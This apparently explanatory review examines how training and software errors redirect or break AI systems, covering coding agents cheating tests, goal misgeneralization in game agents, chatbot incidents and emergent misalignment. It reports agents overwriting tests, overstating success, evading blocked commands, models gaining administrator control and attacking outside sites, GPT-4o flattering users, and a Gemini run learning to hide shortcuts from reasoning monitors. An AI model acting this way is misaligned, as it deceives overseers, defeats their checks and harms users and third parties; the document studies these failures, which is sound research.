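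Rogero describes a benchmark result that fits this pattern, in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks cheated on harder versions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions when faced with hard tasks. The formula does not cover models that cheat when they are not stuck, as Opus 4.8 Max apparently did with most of the fixes it copied. But it suggests that greater capability alone won't solve the problem, because people tend to give better agents harder tasks.

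### Do the exploits stop at the test?

Another objection is that these exploits are shallow. A lookup table for one set of C programs is useless anywhere else, and an agent that has found a loophole in one test may have learned only that trick.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this by giving their trained models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems that was not part of the training. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before any of the training to 41% after it. The models had mostly overwritten the test or changed the target in the arithmetic task, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their code. This looks more like a general tendency to exploit tests than a single memorised trick, although the tendency was much weaker in some models.

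The behaviour can also occur without a software test. In one task that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed, a model had to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions in which agents often overstated their success to users or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2% of sessions contained a severe case.

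Unlike Knight Capital's router, which had no other way to keep trading once someone disconnected it, coding agents can sometimes find another way to continue when they are blocked. When the developers of a Qwen coding model blocked certain commands that agents had used to find answers online, the agents tried other commands. CyberScoop reported that AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible exercise, and that the model, trying to cheat, ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

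The most serious known case happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to Rogero, models in training had spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system to pass messages to each other, and eventually gained administrator control. OpenAI revoked their access and fixed the weaknesses, but within days the models found a new way to communicate. They soon reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

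These models kept working toward the same unintended result after people blocked one route to it, which is strong evidence of a goal. The attacks also required considerable skill, so "shallow" no longer seems the right description of what such agents can do.

Coding agents that exploit faulty tests may only be pursuing a higher score. In most of these cases the agents left the test environment to do better on the test, and as of mid-2026 METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models practised on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks and then sometimes rewrote their own reward functions, though in under 1% of trials. The review questions whether this would happen without an artificial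 series of tasks. Other experiments have found wider misbehaviour, including sabotage, in models that learned to cheat on tests. But agents with no wider ambition can still do harm, because an attack on someone else's computers causes the same damage whatever its purpose.

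## Game-playing agents that keep their skill and pursue the wrong target

The coding agents cheated because their tests rewarded the wrong thing. Two 2022 papers showed that an agent can learn a wrong goal even when its reward is correct in every training case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play simple video games and then changed one feature of each game. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues collected further examples, including one in a language model.

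The design error in these experiments was training agents in too narrow a range of situations to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. In most cases the researchers did this on purpose. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on a correctly specified reward, unlike a reward hacker, which scores well on a flawed one.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so memorising one sequence of jumps would not have helped. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

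The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, the same moves had led to both the coin and the right-hand end, and the agent had learned to go to the end.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and got the same result. They also made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's score. The agent had evidently collected a few of the moved coins only because it bumped into them on the way.

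Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, separately from goal failures, in which it missed the coin but reached the end. They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Placing it at random in just 2% of levels made goal failures much less common, and they fell further as that share rose.

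The researchers counted capability failures on levels like those in training, but counted goal failures on levels with moved coins. The goal failures are therefore the evidence that the agents kept their skill when the coins moved, since an agent cannot reach the end of a CoinRun level without avoiding obstacles.

Correcting 2% of the levels takes little work, but developers have to know which feature to vary. Here the researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they had chosen to keep it constant.

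### Colours, keys and a permeable wall

In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It did so even if the cheese had been placed randomly within a small region around the corner during training, and the habit weakened only when that region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep using a proxy that is already slightly wrong during training.

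In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. After training, the researchers gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, so it could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so this is a wrong goal only if the designer cared about lines.

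A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally the wrong goal made it incompetent even at collecting keys, and it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

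The CoinRun experiments also suggest that two parts of the agent learned different proxies. The training algorithm uses an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an actor with the same proxy would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

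The critic had learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Neither had learned to value the coin, even though the reward had always been for the coin. "Goal" may be the wrong word for what the actor learned, because always moving right could be a fixed habit.

### Telling a goal from a habit

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for this, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two explanations of a path that a system has taken. Under the "agent" explanation, the system has a target and mostly moves towards it. Under the "device" explanation, it follows a fixed table of responses, such as "turn left when facing a wall". For an observed path τ, the two probabilities are

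p(τ | agent) = sum over goals R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p(τ | device) = sum over tables d of p(τ | d) × prior(d).

Each sum averages over every goal or table considered, so an explanation gains little if only one of its many versions fits. The test classifies the behaviour as goal misgeneralization if the system earns a low reward and the agent explanation is more probable on average.

The researchers tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of path generated by a simple program rather than by trained agents. In the table, a lower score means the explanation predicts the path better, and each additional point means the path is about 2.7 times less likely under that explanation.

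| Path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar starting point | 72 | 69 | 6.74% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The second path imitates goal misgeneralization. Its two scores differ by 15.9 points, so the path is about 8 million times more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The third path imitates a system that has memorised one route and cannot navigate anywhere else. It consists mostly of 50 random moves in four directions, and guessing those moves blindly would give a score of 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69. The device explanation scored about as well as blind guessing, and the agent explanation scored slightly worse.

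The test gives the same result for the second and fourth paths, so distinguishing a wrong goal from the right one requires the reward. The checks for the faulty clocks work the same way.

The researchers designed each of these paths to be a clear example of its kind, so they were easy cases. Applying the test more widely requires a list of plausible goals with a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments. They did not run the test on their CoinRun agents. The case for calling "move right" a goal is based on observing those agents get past varied obstacles and arrive at the same place. This behavior meets the loose definition under which a thermostat has a goal, but it doesn't show that the agent represents a destination.

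### One agent, stuck or misled

Shah and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure most directly, by making two different changes to the surroundings of the same trained agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world with obstacles. It was not told the correct order, which changed from game to game. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each incorrect one. In training, a second player controlled by a program sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

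When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They then restored the normal view and replaced the guide with one that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed this guide skilfully around the obstacles and lost more and more reward. It did much worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1.

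The agent could also observe the rewards it had just received, so in principle it could have noticed the first penalty, left the guide and searched for the right order by itself.

The flip destroyed the agent's competence, rather than redirecting it as the other change did, because it affected information the agent needs for every step. The agent steers using a learned connection between what it sees and how it should move, and its training had never included an upside-down view. If the mechanism resembled the Proton rocket's failure, the agent saw its target on the wrong side and kept moving away from it until something blocked the way.

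With the misleading guide, obstacles looked the same and following another player required the same movements as before. Only the relationship between following and reward had changed. The guide had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to check it against the rewards.

Other features of the training probably further strengthened the agent's tendency to follow the guide. The guide sometimes disappeared partway through a game, so the agent had to learn the route while the guide was present. The developers also trained the agent to predict the guide's position, though they never rewarded it directly for following.

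*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a type of planner in which one part predicts what each action will lead to and another estimates how much reward the result will bring. If the predictions are bad, the planner acts incompetently. If the reward estimates are biased, better predictions can make the outcome worse, because the planner gets better at reaching the wrong result. The sphere-visiting agent may not have separate parts like these, but the flip resembles damage to the predictions, and the misleading guide resembles a biased reward estimate.

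By this account, a change tends to destroy capability if it disrupts the information or movements that a skill depends on, and to redirect capability if it leaves those intact but separates the proxy from the intended goal. This hypothesis is reasonable, but two changes to one agent are weak evidence for it.

The comparison also depends on what counts as losing a capability. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if developers can quickly adjust it to do the task well, compared with training a new model from scratch. The stuck agent would presumably recover as soon as the picture was turned the right way up. It still had its skill but couldn't use it, much like the healthy sensor units that shut themselves down on Ariane 5. For anyone relying on the agent, it is still broken, because it does nothing useful while stuck at the edge of the map.

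The difference in reward is the main reason to worry more about a wrong goal than about incompetence. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence can only cause accidents, whereas a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Doing nothing was nearly harmless in the sphere game, but it wouldn't be for a rocket in flight or a car on a motorway. Whether a wrong goal is worse than incompetence therefore depends on what happens when the system stops working.

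### When training leaves room for a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues state two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. An agent trained on a few fixed levels tends to memorise sequences of actions and fails when anything changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not later. CoinRun met both conditions because its levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin.

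Nearly every realistic task also meets these conditions, so they are too weak to predict when an agent will learn the wrong goal. The outcome also depends on which features a network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or comes up more often, and they suggest that something similar happened in human evolution. The keys fit this expectation because the agent had to pick one up before it could open any chest.

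An agent's behaviour can also fall somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. The researchers trained it in games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it in games of 200 steps. In the longer games, the agent often created a distribution shift by destroying all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It still collected apples, but fewer than an agent trained on long games.

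Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed that ordinary training can permit a proxy goal if few enough training levels distinguish it from the intended goal. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score training may stop, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. They proved that if α ≤ ε, some policy will pass training while pursuing the proxy in every level.

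A policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing on levels where the two goals agree and at most 1 point on each level where they differ. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the fraction of levels that distinguish the goals. If that fraction is 1% and training stops once a policy is within 2% of the best score, this policy passes. If 90% of levels distinguish the goals after release, and the policy can lose more than 0.5 points on each of them, its average loss can exceed 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

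The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. In CoinRun, moving the coin to a random position in 2% of levels was enough to change what most agents learned, so training was evidently sensitive to quite rare levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also analysed a remedy in which a second program chooses the training levels. It looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, a shortfall called regret. An agent that ignored the coin would keep getting levels with moved coins until it learned to collect them. They proved that an agent trained nearly perfectly this way will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal.

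The remedy works only if developers can create the revealing situations and score them correctly, which may be impossible when people cannot judge the answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of an AI trained to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, which the engineer therefore cannot label correctly. The paper proves that in such cases, training that accepts any fully capable agent may produce one with the wrong goal. Like the theorem about rare levels, this result shows that the failure is possible but does not establish how likely it is.

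### How often does it happen?

Shah and colleagues warned that they had designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. They asked for systematic work, such as estimating how many features that stay fixed in training lead to a wrong goal when they later change. As of 2026, no study appears to have made that estimate for AI systems in real use.

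The agent with the misleading guide is better evidence than most, because its developers built it to study imitation and did not plan the failure. But it was still a research system in a simulated world. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found only demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, with no cases of real-world harm, and described the evidence as sparse and open to interpretation.

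Two later studies tested far more agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated the 89% preference for the yellow gem. They noticed that the original software shrank each picture before the agent saw it, which made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. The original agent may therefore have sometimes been choosing between a visible object and an invisible one.

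The researchers built a simpler maze without this problem and trained 100 agents in it, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting numbers and the levels it sees. Most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

The likely explanation is that a screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, which the agent receives as separate grids of numbers. An agent can find a yellow line using either grid. If it uses the red grid, it has trouble seeing a green line and goes to the yellow gem, whereas an agent that uses the green grid may go to the line. Both agents do equally well in training, and chance decides which one a developer gets. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore at least partly a preference for one colour channel.

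Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured skill separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. Some agents lost much of their skill when the maze contained a blue line, although they were trained the same way as the others. In another set of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A different agent did worse than random movement whenever both objects were lines of one primary colour. A developer who trained and tested only one agent could easily miss either result.

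Brown and Young (2026) come closest to a systematic measurement in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, or nearly 3 million trials in all. In each trial they recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

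To find out whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the system that ranks chess players. The difference between two scores predicts the choice:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If a cross scores 2, a ring 1 and a diamond 0, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time and over the diamond 88% of the time. Erratic choices would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young calculated scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, compared with about 50% for guessing.

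The agents chose consistently between unfamiliar pairs of objects, though nothing in their training had required it. This is good evidence against Kruel's claim that unintended consequences are on the whole chaotic, at least for agents of this kind. The study also found that preferences learned for a first object persisted after training on a second, so an early mistake about the goal may survive later training on the correct goal.

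Brown and Young's agents generally gave more weight to shape than to colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. The result may depend on details of the network, the pictures or the training, and Brown and Young used only one network design and one seed per agent.

The answer also depends on which changes researchers choose to test. Brown and Young changed the objects but kept the mazes similar, so the agents could navigate much as before and differed mostly in their preferences. A study that flipped pictures or reversed controls would probably find far more loss of skill. To estimate how often errors redirect capability in real use, researchers would need a representative sample of the changes that AI systems meet after release. That sample would be hard to draw, because the list of features that stay fixed during training has no obvious end. Shah and colleagues mention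 the absence of a pandemic and of a major world war as examples.

### Are the known examples serious enough?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals misgeneralize to some degree but rejects the inference that AI systems with wrong goals will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. According to Thorstad, no existing example of goal misgeneralization is nearly severe enough to support that inference, and many examples depend on very simple systems. Thorstad adds that broader training should narrow the range of mistakes. For instance, any current language model can explain why it would be wrong to collect keys and ignore the chests.

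The failures in these experiments were mild. The worst outcome was a negative score in a simulated world, and the agents pursued goals such as walking to a corner. An argument that similar failures would lead to catastrophe needs further premises about the goals and abilities of much more capable systems.

The point about broader training has mixed support. CoinRun agents improved greatly when their training included a small amount of the right variety, as Thorstad would expect. But broad training can still miss the feature that matters. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Gopher had been trained on an enormous amount of text, and its instructions told it to answer once it knew all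 the values, yet it followed a pattern the ten examples shared.

That mistake is harmless, and today's models are much more capable than Gopher. Still, a model's ability to explain a mistake is weak evidence that it will avoid making it. METR found that coding agents cheated while knowing users would not want them to, which fits Bensinger's distinction between understanding people's wishes and acting on them.

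Hadshar raises a different objection, that in real settings a wrong goal may make a system less capable. Researchers found that an image classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, with detecting rulers as the wrong goal. But a system that detects rulers is bad at diagnosing cancer, and Hadshar argues that developers are unlikely to release systems whose goals have gone very wrong in this way.

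For a classifier, "wrong goal" and "lost capability" may describe the same mistakes, because its only output is a label and there is little separate skill to observe. The CoinRun agent's running and jumping, by contrast, are visible whichever goal it pursues. Redirection is therefore easiest to recognise, and probably most dangerous, in systems that carry out long sequences of actions.

Developers may still miss the ruler problem if their test photographs come from the same clinics as the training set, because rulers will again appear more often beside malignant lesions than benign ones.

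## Faults in commercial chatbots: garbled text, flattery and hidden shortcuts

Unlike the game experiments, released chatbots have had faults that nobody planned and that reached real customers. These faults can arise either in training, which produces the model, or in the software that runs it. That software sends each user's message to a server, does the model's arithmetic and picks the words of the reply.

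Reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google partly support the idea that errors in the running software break a chatbot, while errors in the training signal redirect it. This pattern seems natural, because a faulty reward favours particular results and garbled arithmetic does not. The reports don't fit very well with the idea that redirection goes unnoticed for longer, since a redirected model is still skilled enough to pass ordinary quality checks.

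### Nonsense from ChatGPT

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began replying with nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). OpenAI had introduced a bug while changing the running software to improve the service. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that the programs doing the model's arithmetic gave incorrect results on some configurations of graphics chips.

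A language model represents each token by a number. It calculates how likely each token is to come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. OpenAI located the bug in this step and wrote that the model chose slightly wrong numbers. The numbers are only labels, so a slightly wrong number is no better than a very wrong one. If 5,000 stands for "river", 5,001 might stand for "invoice". Each wrong word then makes further ones more likely.

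The bug temporarily broke ChatGPT's ability to write, and its garbled replies were useless until OpenAI installed a fix. ChatGPT then wrote normally again, and the bug had not changed anything the model had learned.

The garbled replies were also easy to notice. Gizmodo reported that users posted screenshots of them. OpenAI announced an investigation on its status page that evening and said seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. It did not publish the time of the first bad reply, so detection could have taken anything from minutes to most of a day.

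Companies react even faster when requests fail outright. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to many of Anthropic's Claude models began to fail, and the company announced an investigation six minutes later (Anthropic, *Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). In a similar incident that September, the announcement came after seven minutes (Anthropic, *Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026). Neither log gives a cause, so these may not have been design errors. A mistake by OpenAI's staff did cause an outage on 19 February 2025, when a misconfigured internal experiment flooded the servers with traffic and many users got blank replies during the next hour and a half (OpenAI, *Elevated errors for ChatGPT*, 2025).

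### Slightly worse answers from Claude

In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the decline to three separate bugs, all in the software that ran its finished models.

One bug sent some requests for Sonnet 4, a Claude model, to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so a reply in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious errors. The third sometimes prevented the software from choosing the most probable next token.

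That last bug affected the same step as ChatGPT's, but it did much less harm. If the best next word is "large" and the software cannot choose it, the model will often write "big" instead. The stray characters were a partial breakage, and the other two bugs are better described as mild degradation.

Mild faults were hard to find. The misrouting bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and Anthropic wrote that it had trouble telling the early reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. As a hypothetical example, if users normally complained about 5% of answers and about half of the misrouted ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the complaint rate to about 5.4%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests, which would raise the rate to about 12% under the same assumptions.

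The three bugs also overlapped, and their mixed symptoms did not point to any single cause, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The company began to investigate in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. By then the misrouting bug had been active for about three weeks. It lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to the status report quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). On 12 September the company was still finding damage and added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

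Something similar happened the next spring, when Anthropic spent about a month looking into complaints, mainly about its programming tool Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes Anthropic had made. It had changed how much reasoning the model did by default, changed how the tool stored earlier work, which lost some of the model's previous reasoning, and added an instruction meant to make answers less wordy. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so the models had kept their ability but the tool was getting less out of them.

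### An update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

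OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the error to training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of users, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

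Each of these changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Let a be the number of points by which the main signal prefers a frank answer to a flattering one, let b be the number by which the buttons prefer the flattering one, and let v be the buttons' share of the total weight. Training favours flattery when

v × b > (1 − v) × a, or equivalently v > a / (a + b).

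If a is 2 and b is 3, flattery wins when v exceeds 40%. A change that raises v from zero to 25% leaves the frank answer ahead, by 1.5 points to 0.75. A second change of the same size raises v to 50%, and flattery wins by 1.5 points to 1. This calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because OpenAI did not publish its weights and some of its changes did not involve weights.

This was redirection by the checks used for the clocks. OpenAI's pre-release evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, so there was no sign of a general loss of skill. The model showed the same unintended tendency to tell people what they wanted to hear in conversations about very different things. This contradicted OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behavior, which explicitly discourage flattery.

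The tendency was not very hard to counteract, though. OpenAI reduced much of the harm within hours by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The coding agents that looked for new shortcuts after their developers blocked old ones gave much stronger evidence of a goal.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had shown that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the measurements and the trial users' reactions were positive.

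### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, like the coding agents' exploits. The run did not contribute to any released model.

A model penalised for describing shortcuts in its reasoning can improve its score in two ways. It can stop taking shortcuts and lose the reward they bring, or it can keep taking them without writing about them and lose almost no reward. Training should therefore favour the second option unless the model needs to write about a shortcut to carry it out.

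The results fit that prediction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives three measurements, in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often words associated with shortcuts appeared | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

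Open discussion of shortcuts thus fell by 61%, but this figure measures vocabulary, not the number of shortcuts. The last row is a share of the shortcuts taken, not of all the model's answers.

Combining the figures gives a rough estimate, assuming the features of the model's solutions are a fair guide to how many shortcuts it took. If the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, it would have mentioned about 89 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning about 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. If so, most of the fall in vocabulary came from the model writing less about each shortcut, or less about shortcuts it considered but did not take.

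Google also examined a comparable run in which it hid the model's thoughts, presumably from whatever was scoring them. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because a model can learn more shortcuts in any training run that rewards them.

This is a narrow kind of redirection. The model already tended to take shortcuts, and the penalty was meant to reduce them. Training instead made the model better at avoiding the penalty. The figures cover only shortcuts, so they do not show whether the model's general ability changed.

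### Does the location of the error predict the outcome?

No error in the running software gave a model a clear new goal, but both errors in the training signal pushed a model toward a particular unintended result. The expectation about location holds so far.

However, most of the faults in running the models still left users with something useful. The exceptions were ChatGPT's nonsense and the outages. Two of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025, and all three of its changes in 2026, made answers somewhat worse. A finished model seems able to stay useful despite a fair number of faults in the software around it, as long as that software outputs most words as the model calculated them.

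The instruction to be less wordy also makes it harder to separate running software from training. It was part of the running software, but it was also a specification because it set out what kind of answer the model should give. A model can follow such an instruction competently and produce worse answers as a result. Instructions can also improve a model's behavior. OpenAI first repaired GPT-4o with new instructions that made it less sycophantic, and later replaced the model. Badly written instructions can presumably steer a model toward something its developers don't want.

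A better distinction may therefore be between the parts of a system that carry out the model's choices, such as arithmetic programs and servers, and the parts that influence those choices, such as rewards, penalties and system prompts. Errors in the parts that carry out choices tend to lower the quality of the output, while errors in the parts that influence choices can redirect the model toward wrong goals.

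Design errors can also destroy capability. Some of the research models trained with faulty judges ended up writing "Thought Process:" or nothing at all, even though the fault was in the reward. None of the companies' incidents involved such a model, but a ruined model would fail the mathematics and coding tests that OpenAI runs before a release. GPT-4o's flattery got through because those tests did not measure it. The four incidents became known through publicity, so they cannot show how often either outcome occurs.

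### Which faults took longest to find?

| Fault | Where the error was | Outcome | Time to detection | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's nonsense, 2024 | Running software | Breakage | Less than a day | Plainly garbled replies |
| Claude's misrouted requests, 2025 | Running software | Mild degradation | About three weeks until an investigation began | Growing complaints |
| Changes to Claude Code, 2026 | Running software and instructions | Mild degradation | About a month of investigation | Complaints |
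| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Training signal | Redirection | About three days after release began | User feedback and internal signals |
| Google's penalty, 2026 | Training signal | Narrow redirection | Not published | Comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions |

These times are not strictly comparable, because the companies reported different stages of their investigations. Even so, the one redirected model that reached the public was found much sooner than the mildly degraded ones, which suggests that redirection is not always the hardest fault to notice.

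The share of replies affected and how different they looked explain the order better. OpenAI released the flattering model to everyone within two days, and the change in its manner was obvious to many users. Anthropic's misrouting at first affected fewer than 1% of requests, and the slightly worse answers looked much like ordinary bad ones.

Quality checks can miss redirection, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o, but they can also miss lost capability, as Anthropic's evaluations did with Claude's degraded answers. The two sets of checks failed for different reasons. Anthropic's were not sensitive enough, and a larger sample or a harder test would have had a better chance of showing the decline. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident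 that people liked the new version. The Proton rocket's comparison of its three inverted yaw sensors had a similar weakness.

OpenAI's testers and the wider public could notice the flattery because they judged the replies by a different standard. This kind of detection works only if people reading the output can see the unwanted behaviour. In Google's run, the behaviour became less visible as training went on. A developer who monitored the run by counting words about shortcuts would have recorded a 61% improvement, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.

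## Models trained on insecure code

The companies' faults each had one main outcome, but some training errors make the same model give both broken and harmful answers, and researchers have counted the two separately. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security hole. When the researchers asked about other subjects, the model sometimes recommended violence or crime, or called for the enslavement of humanity. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on narrow flawed examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), both with insecure code and with incorrect advice on subjects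 such as health, law and car maintenance.

Betley and colleagues also trained copies of the model on two control sets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. Neither caused the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The educational set's result suggests that the model responded to the apparent intent behind the code, not to the security holes themselves. However, a later experiment did not find this contrast. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), between 1.8% and 5.3% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8% for the educational version, with wide margins of error.

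### Counting broken and misaligned answers

A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, which is roughly whether the answer makes sense as a reply to the question. An answer usually counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish does not qualify.

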